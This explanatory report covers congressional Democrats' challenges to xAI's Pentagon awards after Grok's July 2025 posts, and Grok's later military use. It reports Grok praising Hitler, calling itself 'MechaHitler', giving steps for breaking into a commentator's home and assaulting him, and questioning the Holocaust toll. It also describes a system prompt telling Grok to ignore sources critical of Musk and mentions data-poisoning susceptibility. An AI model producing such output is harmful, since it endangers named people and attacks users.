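# Elizabeth Warren and congressional Democrats against xAI's Pentagon contract after Grok's antisemitic posts

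## Grok's July 2025 posts and the Pentagon award

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Six days earlier, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had published a series of antisemitic posts on the social network X, several of them praising Adolf Hitler. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and other Democrats in Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify choosing xAI. They cited the posts, Musk's recent job in the federal government, and the lack of published evidence that the Pentagon had tested Grok for safety. The dispute was still unresolved in 2026, by which time the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to put xAI's models on classified military networks.

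### xAI, Grok and Musk's time in government

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company launched Grok that November as an alternative to chatbots he regards as left-leaning. Grok has its own account on X, which Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag the account with a question, and it replies in a public post of a few hundred characters. Other users can therefore see a bad answer that most chatbots would show only to the person who asked.

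Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, lists three earlier incidents from the first half of 2025. In February users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes, and another reply that month cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. An xAI engineer attributed the February instruction to one employee, and the company attributed the South Africa replies to an "unauthorized modification".

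xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported. The Pentagon's list of AI suppliers from May 2026 accordingly has SpaceX in xAI's place.

Musk was also a government official from Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, until the end of that May. DW reported that Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort, by executive order at the start of his second term. Musk led it as a special government employee, a temporary federal post with adjusted ethics rules and a limit of 130 days of government work in a year. Holders of the post can keep a private job. Fortune (2025) reported that Steve Davis, a DOGE colleague with the same status, stayed on as chief executive of the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm. Good Morning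 America counted 130 days from the inauguration to reach May 30, though the exact date depended on how many days Musk had worked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Departs US Government With His Business Empire in Flux* (2025). Musk announced his exit on May 28. A senior official told ABC News that he would remain an unofficial adviser to the president.

The Pentagon award came about six weeks after Musk's government job ended. In between, Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) put the total value of those contracts over the years at more than $38 billion. The quarrel complicates any suspicion that Musk's standing with the president won xAI the award, but some of his ties below the president survived. Katie Miller, an ally of Musk's in the administration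 and the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had by Mathews' account gone to work for xAI, and she promoted its government products on the day of the announcement.

### From July 4 to July 14

On Friday, July 4, Musk posted that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the holiday weekend, the company changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each user's question. According to Czopek, the new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI released a code update that it later blamed for what followed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length the company statement that gives this time.

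The worst posts appeared on Tuesday, July 8. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had celebrated the deaths of children in floods at a Texas summer camp. Grok wrongly identified a person in a screenshot as Steinberg, then cited the surname as evidence, using a stock phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. CBS News reported that the chatbot acknowledged the misidentification several times but still returned to antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. When one user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When a user asked why, it described round-ups and camps as an effective method.

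In other posts Grok called itself "MechaHitler," which a later post described as satire drawn from a video game. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) reports that Grok also complained about "disproportionate" Jewish representation in Hollywood, and Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reports that it threatened Turkey's president and directed obscene abuse at a Polish leader. In a letter to Musk, a group of lawmakers wrote that Grok had used one trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times within an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

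Grok also produced violent posts about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and political commentator with some 100,000 followers on X. Lubin reported in *Grok's latest disturbing messages include step-by-step instructions for a break-in and rape* that another user asked Grok that same Tuesday how to break into Stancil's home. Grok gave steps for the break-in, an assault on Stancil and the disposal of his body. In MPR News' *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* (2025), Stancil recalls that Grok refused violent prompts like these until the update. The comparison rests on one user's experience, but it arguably matters more to a buyer of the software than the slurs do, because it concerns whether Grok's safeguards against helping with violence were still working.

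xAI put the life of the faulty update at 16 hours, which would end it at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8, or 6 p.m. on the East Coast. That fits the record of posts. Around 6 p.m. Eastern, Grok's account described the Hitler posts as an error from an earlier version, and about an hour later a further message promised to remove the posts and to block hate speech before publication. The company paused the chatbot's replies that evening. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, which drew a complaint of its own when it appeared to look up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11.

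The Pentagon announced the award the following Monday. Grok was back on X by then, and Task & Purpose reported that it still appeared to be using the MechaHitler name that afternoon. The models xAI offered to the government that day included Grok 4, but the July 8 posts came from Grok 3, running under instructions xAI had written for X.

### The four agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed the military's adoption of data tools and AI, made the awards. Its July 14 release named four recipients, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It called them "frontier AI" companies, meaning developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI had received its award in June, when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quoted an official promising more partnerships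 within weeks. The July announcement added the other three (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*).

A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement, and it can end up paying far less. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about one percent of that agreement's ceiling, according to its notice of the award. The CDAO's release gave no such figure for xAI. Task & Purpose treated four ceilings totaling $800 million as spending when it wrote that the Pentagon was going to spend almost $1 billion.

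Reports also differ on what kind of contract this was. DefenseScoop described OpenAI's award in June as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a flexible form the Pentagon may use for research and prototypes. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) describes the four firms as competing for task orders, and DefenseScoop later described indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the government orders and pays as needs arise. The first description is better supported because it matches the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI and because contract papers that came out in 2026 describe prototype work for all four companies.

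Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, as Lawfare points out, so more depends on the terms the two sides write into the deal. A prototype can also lead to a larger purchase. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company's project was structured to allow a follow-on production agreement.

The companies were to build "agentic workflows", chains of tasks that an AI model carries out with some independence. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agentic system splits a goal into steps, uses other software such as a database or a search tool, and checks the results as it goes. A supply officer might ask one to find a shortage of spare parts, compare suppliers and draft the order. The CDAO did not specify which tasks it wanted done. A list it drew up in 2024 for another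 AI program ranged from command and control, intelligence and weapons testing to human resources and health records, and the harm an error could do varies enormously across these areas.

The CDAO also did not publish any account of how it had vetted the models. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official promised to assess risks "as part of" the prototyping, which would take place after the award. The official would not say whether the office had placed any orders.

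The contracts were not public until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and its AI strategy, join tabletop exercises, and forecast the risks of their products. The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

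Redactions cover much of the rest, including the deliverables that later amendments added. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section on "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out. The xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for xAI's documents on classified networks, so the section may be missing only because the government had not yet handed over everything.

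Even the released pages may not match what the parties signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in OpenAI's signed contract, then retracted that and said the document was not the final version.

xAI had a second piece of government news on July 14, which is easy to confuse with the Pentagon award. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, had added the company's products to its schedule, a catalogue from which every federal agency can buy. xAI (2025) presented the two as separate milestones, and FedScoop likewise reported two partnerships. Both came with the launch of Grok for Government, the company's line of products for public agencies.

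A place on the schedule lets civilian agencies buy from a company without committing any of them to a purchase. GSA told Mathews that it welcomes all American companies that abide by its terms. The Pentagon, by contrast, had picked four firms for prototype work, so the Democrats addressed their question about the choice of xAI to Hegseth.

### What a senator's letter can do

A letter from a single senator has no legal force. Senators can ask a department or company any question and set a deadline, but the recipient can answer partially, late or not at all. The power to compel documents and testimony by subpoena belongs to the Senate, the House and their committees. Republicans held the majority in both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so they controlled the committees.

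On July 21, 2025, fourteen senators and two House members, including the Republicans James Lankford and Christopher Smith, signed the letter with the count of neo-Nazi posts. They asked Musk what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok and whether those tests had shown any warning signs. They could only "respectfully request" written answers by August 11. The letter did not mention the Pentagon award, and Warren did not sign it.

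Warren has somewhat more power over defense matters than most senators because she sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee oversees the Pentagon, drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill and holds hearings on nominees for senior defense posts. Members can question the defense secretary and other officials in public and propose amendments to the bill. Like any senator, Warren can also slow a nomination by withholding consent to a quick vote, but she cannot issue a subpoena on her own.

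A year after the award, and despite her earlier letters, Warren complained that the department was still giving "virtually no details" about the terms of its AI contracts (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, July 2026). The Intercept published its findings from the contract papers two months later.

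## The case Warren and other Democrats made

Warren first wrote to Hegseth about AI contracts on May 28, 2025, nearly seven weeks before the Pentagon announced the xAI award. Her letter was about vendor lock-in, in which a customer builds so much around one supplier's software that it can no longer afford to leave, and did not mention Grok. In April, the White House's Office of Management and Budget had told federal agencies to avoid such dependence when buying AI, but it had exempted national security systems. Warren still asked how the Pentagon would handle the problem. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (2025) gives June 11 as her deadline.

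Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, had a bill on the same subject. It would direct the Pentagon to award AI and cloud contracts competitively, to favor systems that work with one another, and to consider using several cloud providers at once.

Warren also asked how the Pentagon would make sure that vendors collected and kept agency data only when a contract required it, MeriTalk reported. Taylor and Ulmer, in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, cited a Reuters report from the week before that Musk's DOGE team was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data, possibly in violation of conflict-of-interest laws. They also wrote that Hegseth had met Musk and members of the xAI team at the Pentagon on May 21. Warren may have had Musk in mind, since she had criticized his businesses for years, but she framed her concerns about competition and data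 as rules for every vendor and put them in writing before the MechaHitler posts and the award.

### The September letter

On September 10, 2025, eight weeks after the award, Warren wrote to Hegseth about xAI alone. She made several arguments, and her evidence supports some much better than others.

One of Warren's arguments was that Grok is unreliable. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) lists errors in names, dates and details in Grok's answers about historical events and natural disasters. Warren conceded that all generative AI makes such mistakes, but thought Grok was different because Musk had asked X users to help train it with politically incorrect facts, and some had responded with conspiracy theories. She warned, in a passage that MeriTalk quotes, that Grok's misinformation "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making". If she was right, a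 military planner would have reason to trust Grok less than the three rival models. But her office published examples only from Grok, so they do not show whether it is less reliable than the others, and Musk's invitation does not establish how many of the replies xAI used.

Warren raised the hateful posts as a separate problem, reminding Hegseth that he was responsible for ensuring that every servicemember is treated with dignity and respect. A chatbot that attacked Jewish users during routine work would fail that standard even if its answers were otherwise accurate. She cited the July episode and Grok's earlier replies about the Holocaust and "white genocide". Nobody disputed that Grok had written these things, but it was unclear whether the version the Pentagon was buying could do the same.

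Warren blamed the July posts on weak safety filters, the training and screening software that keep a model from answering dangerous requests. She wrote that Grok did not appear to have the usual filters, and quoted a report that it would readily give advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Footnotes in one of her later letters cite a Vox article of February 28, 2025, as the source of the quotation. The article appeared more than four months before xAI released Grok 4, so it describes an older model than the newest one offered to the Pentagon. Grok's July instructions for breaking into Will Stancil's home were more recent evidence for the same point.

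OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed new safeguards because their models seemed close to being able to help make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had mentioned nothing similar, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, which credits The Verge for the comparison. xAI's silence is weak evidence that it had no such protections, but it left a buyer with less to check. Warren did not address the military's legitimate reasons to ask a model about weapons and attacks, or the possibility that some officials may have counted a permissive model as an advantage, as the draft OpenAI clause on refusals suggests.

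The argument about Musk himself was the most serious and the hardest to prove. Warren cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. She also cited analysts who thought xAI lacked the reputation or track record that usually precedes such an award. Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* reports that Warren also said xAI had not been in contention for this kind of contract before March 2025, when Musk was working for the government.

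In her March 2026 letter, Warren footnoted an NBC News report of July 22, 2025, whose headline attributes the account of xAI's late addition to a former defense employee, so this part of her case seems to depend heavily on one person. If the account is correct, someone added xAI after the selection had begun, but that does not establish who or why. The CDAO could have decided on its own that a young company's models had become good enough to try. Warren stopped short of an accusation and wrote that the circumstances "raise questions" about undue consideration for Musk. Hegseth's meeting with the xAI team in May gave her grounds to ask, though it is not evidence that he and Musk discussed the award.

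While Musk led DOGE, he had access to sensitive contracting, personnel and national security data, and Warren suspected that he and his companies might be benefiting from it improperly. If xAI had used that data in its bid, it would have had an unfair advantage over its rivals. Warren also saw no indication that the contract limited what Musk could collect about national security or his competitors. DefenseScoop reported that she also feared he could use servicemembers' personal data to train his AI. The Pentagon had not published the contract, so it could have contained the limits she wanted.

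Warren's last argument was again about lock-in, and she repeated almost word for word a sentence from her May letter about higher prices, concentrated risk and stifled innovation. This is her weakest argument against xAI, because dropping the company would have left the Pentagon with three suppliers instead of four. It is stronger when combined with her argument about data, because a vendor that could keep what it learned from military records would have an advantage its competitors could not match and would be harder for the Pentagon to replace.

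Warren acknowledged the other three awards but called xAI's "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that she had not written to Hegseth about Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Only part of her case was unique to xAI, namely its owner's recent access to Pentagon records and Grok's July posts. Her other objections applied to all four vendors, since every model makes errors and any vendor could lock in a customer or misuse its data.

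She asked Hegseth to reply by September 24. DefenseScoop counted dozens of questions in the letter, which her office condensed to five:

- Did officials ever discuss the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee?
- Did the contract go through a "DOGE review"?
- What is xAI's scope of work?
- How does the Pentagon plan to bring Grok into its operations?
- Who is accountable if Grok causes an operational or security failure?

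The second question matters because a DOGE review could have had Musk's former team judging a contract for his company. Field reported that Warren also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three. The answer would have tested her claim that the award was unique more directly than the answer to any other question on the list.

### Schumer, the House members and Ossoff's group

Twenty House members wrote to Musk before Warren acted, on July 10, four days before the award. Tom Suozzi of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, both Democrats, led the letter with Don Bacon of Nebraska, the only Republican to sign it. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), published by Gottheimer's office, reproduces the letter's seven questions, which cover what xAI had changed before July 4, what Grok's training data contained and what would prevent a repeat.

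The lawmakers noted that Grok had repeatedly attributed its new behavior to "Elon's recent tweaks", but this was poor evidence because chatbots often invent explanations of their own programming. Their fourth question was much better. They asked why an observer should not conclude that the bias lay in the model itself if Grok produced Nazi ideology once certain filters were off. The answer matters greatly to a buyer because a fault in the model could affect any product built on it, including Grok for Government, while a fault in the instructions for X would affect only X. According to Jewish Insider, xAI told the lawmakers in August that the model was not to blame. The bipartisan letter of July 21, which included questions about testing, came after this one.

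Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was among the first to attack the award itself. In a short floor speech on July 15, printed in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI*, he called the award "dangerous" and said the administration had to explain how it came about, what its terms were and why national security did not deserve a higher standard. He also said that the same model that had called itself MechaHitler would soon be used in the Pentagon. That was an overstatement, since the posts came from Grok 3 as xAI had configured it for X.

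Three days later ten Jewish House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. Laura Friedman of California led them, and six of the ten had also signed the July 10 letter to Musk. Their main concern was control. The posts had followed so soon after Musk announced an improved Grok that they asked whether he could reach into the government version too. The Office of Representative Laura Friedman's *Rep. Friedman Leads Jewish House Members Demanding Answers on $200M Pentagon Contract* (2025) lists what they wanted to know:

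- whether the Pentagon had independently verified that Musk could not, on his own, alter Grok for Government or see classified material in it
- which technical, procedural and contractual safeguards prevented unauthorized changes, and whether the Pentagon had to approve changes
- whether the Pentagon had audited Grok since July 8 and could confirm that the causes of the posts would never reappear in military use

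This is arguably a better argument than Warren's about the same posts, because it does not depend on showing that Grok's model is bigoted. Whatever caused the July posts, xAI's own accounts of the February and May incidents showed that Grok's public behavior could change at short notice, and a buyer could reasonably ask who could change the copy it was buying. The Pentagon could have answered with access records and a rule on who approves updates. Demanding a promise that such outputs would "never reappear" was less reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that about a language model.

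Friedman's group also tied the award to Hegseth's defense of his press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, against accusations of antisemitism. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) quotes the members accusing the department of "turning a blind eye to antisemitism in its own ranks".

Democratic senators raised the issue again after Hegseth announced at SpaceX in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Jon Ossoff of Georgia and five others wrote to him on February 9. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026) names the others as Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Dick Durbin, John Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock. The senators cited Grok's antisemitic posts and the fake pornographic images it had also produced of real people, including children.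 They dated Grok's reply questioning the Holocaust death toll to the summer of 2025, but it was from May.

The letter, published by the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), set a deadline of March 2. The senators asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed the earlier incidents before Hegseth's announcement, and whether it had compared Grok with other models. Warren's argument about reliability had lacked such a comparison. SpaceX, already a defense contractor, had bought xAI, and the senators also asked whether it would now be able to see what Pentagon staff typed into Grok and what Grok replied.

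### Warren's letters of 2026

In late February 2026, news broke that the Pentagon had agreed to let xAI into classified systems, and Warren wrote to Hegseth again on March 15. She now gave the antisemitic posts only part of one sentence. Her main worry was that Grok might leak secrets or be vulnerable to attack, and she cited press reports that officials at several agencies had warned about its security (Warren, 2026).

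Warren cited the hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had turned up in Google's search results in 2025. Google cannot search a classified network, so this is evidence about xAI's care with its users' data more than about the danger Warren described. She also cited "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a system relies on to distort its answers. People who had reviewed Grok for government use told the Wall Street Journal that it was more susceptible to this than other models. That weakness could matter on a classified network too, because a model may have taken in the bad data before anyone installs it.

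Warren made ten requests, with responses due March 30, that were more demanding than her September ones. She had previously asked whether officials discussed the contract with Musk. Now she wanted the classified agreement itself and copies of the emails, text messages and meeting notes about it that the Pentagon had exchanged with Musk, his representatives and xAI's employees. She asked what would stop Grok from contributing to targeting errors. She also asked whether Grok had gone through test and evaluation, the Pentagon's formal process for checking that a system works and is safe before troops rely on it. Her September questions, as published by her office, had covered accountability for failures but not testing.

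By July, xAI was no longer the main subject. On May 1, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, to put AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to MeriTalk, Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for highly restricted classified data. The department said it could use the technology for any lawful purpose. Warren objected that the law permits a great deal. She wrote that no statute bans autonomous weapons in war and that the Pentagon already buys commercial data that includes personal information about Americans.

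Warren sent two letters on July 6, both with a deadline of July 20. In the one to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and the reasons for any differences among them. She named xAI in one question, about how its February terms compared with those of May. Two more general questions returned to her earlier concerns about how the Pentagon chose its suppliers and how it tested their models against one another. She did not mention Grok's outputs. The suspicion of favoritism had shifted to Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model, and she asked whether officials had been in contact with Donald Trump Jr. about its award.

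The second letter went to Musk and the heads of six other companies. OpenAI was not among them, but Warren had written to its chief executive in March, when she also challenged Hegseth over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Warren (2026) asked each company for its signed agreement and asked what its cleared staff could see of the military's queries. She also asked whether a company's safety team could stop a use that crossed one of the company's red lines.

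In 2025, Friedman's group had feared that xAI's owner would have too much control over the military's AI. Warren's new questions reflected a fear that the companies would have too little. The two positions are compatible, since a contract could bar a vendor from secretly changing a model and still let it refuse certain uses. But Musk's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms would have counted in his favor under the first concern and against him under the second.

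None of these lawmakers asked Hegseth to cancel or suspend the xAI award, so the Pentagon could have answered all their questions and kept xAI. Warren's letters to him sought information or documents, as did Friedman's and Ossoff's, and Schumer demanded an explanation. Friedman's group came closest to calling for exclusion when they wrote that Musk's disregard for safeguards "cannot be allowed inside federal systems", but they asked only for verification and an audit. The House members did tell Musk to take down the offensive posts, and in July 2026 Warren urged the companies to publish their contracts.

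## What the Pentagon and xAI answered

The Pentagon gave no public reason for choosing xAI in particular. The reasons in its July 14, 2025 release applied to all four companies. The CDAO described a "commercial-first approach" of adopting models that American companies had already built. The awards would give the department experience with the most advanced of these models and teach the companies what the military needed. Doug Matty, who then headed the office, expected commercial products to speed up the use of AI in combat tasks, intelligence and business systems. The CDAO made the awards under its own contracting authority and cited them as proof that Pentagon buying could keep pace with new technology.

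This is a good case for buying from several AI companies at once. Only a handful of American firms make models of this class, and xAI had just released Grok 4. If the aim was to try the leading models on military tasks, the Pentagon would have needed a reason to leave xAI out. But the CDAO defined frontier companies partly by their work on the risks of AI, and it did not say what xAI had done about those risks or mention Grok's posts from the week before.

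When Warren wrote to Hegseth that September, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon about her concerns and whether he planned to respond. A spokesperson replied, "For Congressional correspondence, the department responds directly to the author." xAI did not respond to the outlet. No published answer to Warren, Friedman's group or Ossoff's group is known, though the Pentagon may have answered any of them privately. Warren was still complaining about the Pentagon's secrecy in July 2026, so any answer she received had not satisfied her.

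### xAI's "unintended update"

xAI was more forthcoming. In August 2025 Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, answered the letter that Suozzi, Gottheimer and Bacon had sent to Musk on July 10. Jewish Insider obtained her reply, in which she blamed the antisemitic posts on "an unintended update" and called the problem "a bug, plain and simple".

Lim attributed the posts to the software around Grok's language model. When someone tags Grok on X, a program collects the post, adds xAI's instructions and passes the whole text to the model, which writes the reply. Lim wrote that a change to this program the day before the posts had brought back old instructions, which told Grok to speak bluntly even when its answer was politically incorrect and to match the tone of whoever was asking. Grok therefore gave extremist replies to extremist users.

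xAI had changed nothing in the model itself, according to Lim, and other services that relied on the model were unaffected. The company deleted the old instructions, added tests before each release and published data about the X bot for outsiders to examine. Her account was consistent with xAI's apology in July, which, as The Hill's *xAI scores Pentagon contract* reported, had also blamed a code update "independent of the underlying language model".

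If Lim was right, this is the best answer anyone has given to the Democrats' use of the July posts, because the fault was in software built for X and Pentagon staff would not be using Grok through X. Suozzi told Jewish Insider he was "encouraged" by how thorough the reply was, but added that companies racing to build the most successful product had to guard against bigoted outputs.

Lim's reply only partly answered the House members' question about bias in the model's training, because instructions can bring out only what a model is already able to write. Other large models can produce hateful text too, since developers train nearly all of them on vast amounts of web text, some of it hateful. Earlier that year, the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, had reported "concerning" antisemitic and anti-Israel bias in models from Meta and Google. But a well-trained model should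 decline to praise Hitler even when its instructions tell it to be blunt and to copy the user's tone. By Lim's account, a few lines of instructions were enough to override whatever Grok had learned to refuse.

A fair test would have compared Grok's replies with those of rival models given the same instructions. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a test, so the question about training remains unanswered.

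The word "unintended" also needs qualification, because the instructions xAI deliberately gave Grok over the July 4 weekend were much like the ones Lim said had returned by accident, and both may have contributed to the posts. Lim also wrote that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, but these missed a fault that users found within a day. After the incidents of February and May, a buyer might be relieved to learn that the model was sound and still worry about how xAI controls its releases.

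### From the SpaceX speech to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon kept expanding its use of Grok. In December 2025 it had opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff use commercial AI models, which at first offered only Google's Gemini. On January 12, 2026, Hegseth announced at SpaceX's site in Texas that Grok would join the portal "later this month", and he thanked Musk. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that the announcement came only days after the outcry over Grok's sexualized deepfakes began.

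Hegseth did not address Warren's letter in the remarks the department published. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him saying that "speed wins". He said the department would now treat barriers to work such as data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation as operational risks. A new team could waive any requirement that was not written into law. Warren saw the lack of published testing as a reason to hold back, but Hegseth argued that holding back is dangerous too, because an enemy that adopts AI sooner may win. His argument is serious, but it supports fast testing at least as much as it supports less testing.

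He also redefined "responsible AI" for the department as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the law, and ruled out models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Grok could plausibly meet the condition about fighting wars better than more restrictive rivals. But Warren had criticized its truthfulness, listing its factual errors, and the department's account of the speech gives no standard for judging whether Grok or any other model is truthful enough.

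The agreement to use Grok in classified systems followed in February. Until then, the only model available on those systems was Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. A defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude, which gave it a practical motive for the deal unrelated to Musk's standing in Washington.

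The Pentagon widened its field of AI suppliers on May 1, 2026, by making agreements with eight companies. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reported that one aim was to help staff combine data from many sources. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) listed SpaceX alongside Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The wider group makes it harder to argue that xAI was still getting special treatment in 2026, but it has no bearing on how the company got its first award.

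Grok opened on GenAI.mil on August 31, about seven months later than Hegseth had promised. The delay may have had little to do with Grok's record, because OpenAI's ChatGPT, which officials had also promised, arrived on the same day. By the Pentagon's count, the portal already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The department gave modest examples of uses for Grok for Government, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management for logisticians.

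In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), an unnamed official explained the expansion by saying that the department was moving at "wartime speed" and building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". This is the Pentagon's most direct reply to any of Warren's arguments. An employee who distrusts an answer from Grok can now ask Gemini or ChatGPT the same question.

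The models had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. This partly addresses the Democrats' concerns about the privacy of military records. But Impact Level 5 is a data protection standard, so a model could meet it and still get facts wrong or insult users.

### Stanley's sworn statement

The Pentagon's strongest public endorsement of Grok came in a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over dozens of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, arguing that running them without permits broke the Clean Air Act. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data center that xAI uses to train Grok. Daly and Condon (2026), in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, report that on June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, partly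 on national security grounds.

Its evidence included a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth had named in January as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley wrote that the military relies on versions of xAI's commercial products that he called the "Grok Gov Model". They run inside the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) quotes the uses he listed: "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

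Stanley said Maven had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28. He said this showed the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible. He argued that losing the data center's power would be harmful because the Pentagon needed xAI to keep improving Grok and might need much more computing capacity in a crisis.

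The Justice Department added that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support the Pentagon's national security work, and one of three for Secret and Top Secret networks, according to Gizmodo. Lawyers for the NAACP dismissed the security argument as a pretext. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law firm on the case, called the government's motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies", according to Mississippi Free Press (2026).

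xAI went on to make the same argument itself. In an October 12 brief to a federal appeals court, the company wrote that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The trial court refused the Justice Department's bid to end the case on October 19. Four days later the government filed a new complaint that again cited the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown rejected the company's claims that the turbines were exempt from permits and that such private suits are unconstitutional. She could decide both points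 without judging whether Stanley was right about Grok.

Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military was using Grok in targeting by June 2026, since he made it under oath and his office oversees the Pentagon's AI. It is much weaker evidence of how much Grok contributed to the strikes. Common Dreams attributed the 2,000 targets to the Grok model, but the AFP report carried by L'Orient Today, *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), quotes Stanley crediting Maven as a whole.

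Stanley also did not say which 96 hours he meant. The war began five days after news of xAI's agreement on classified systems, and in March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude in the campaign. If he meant the first days of the war, Grok had had very little time to contribute.

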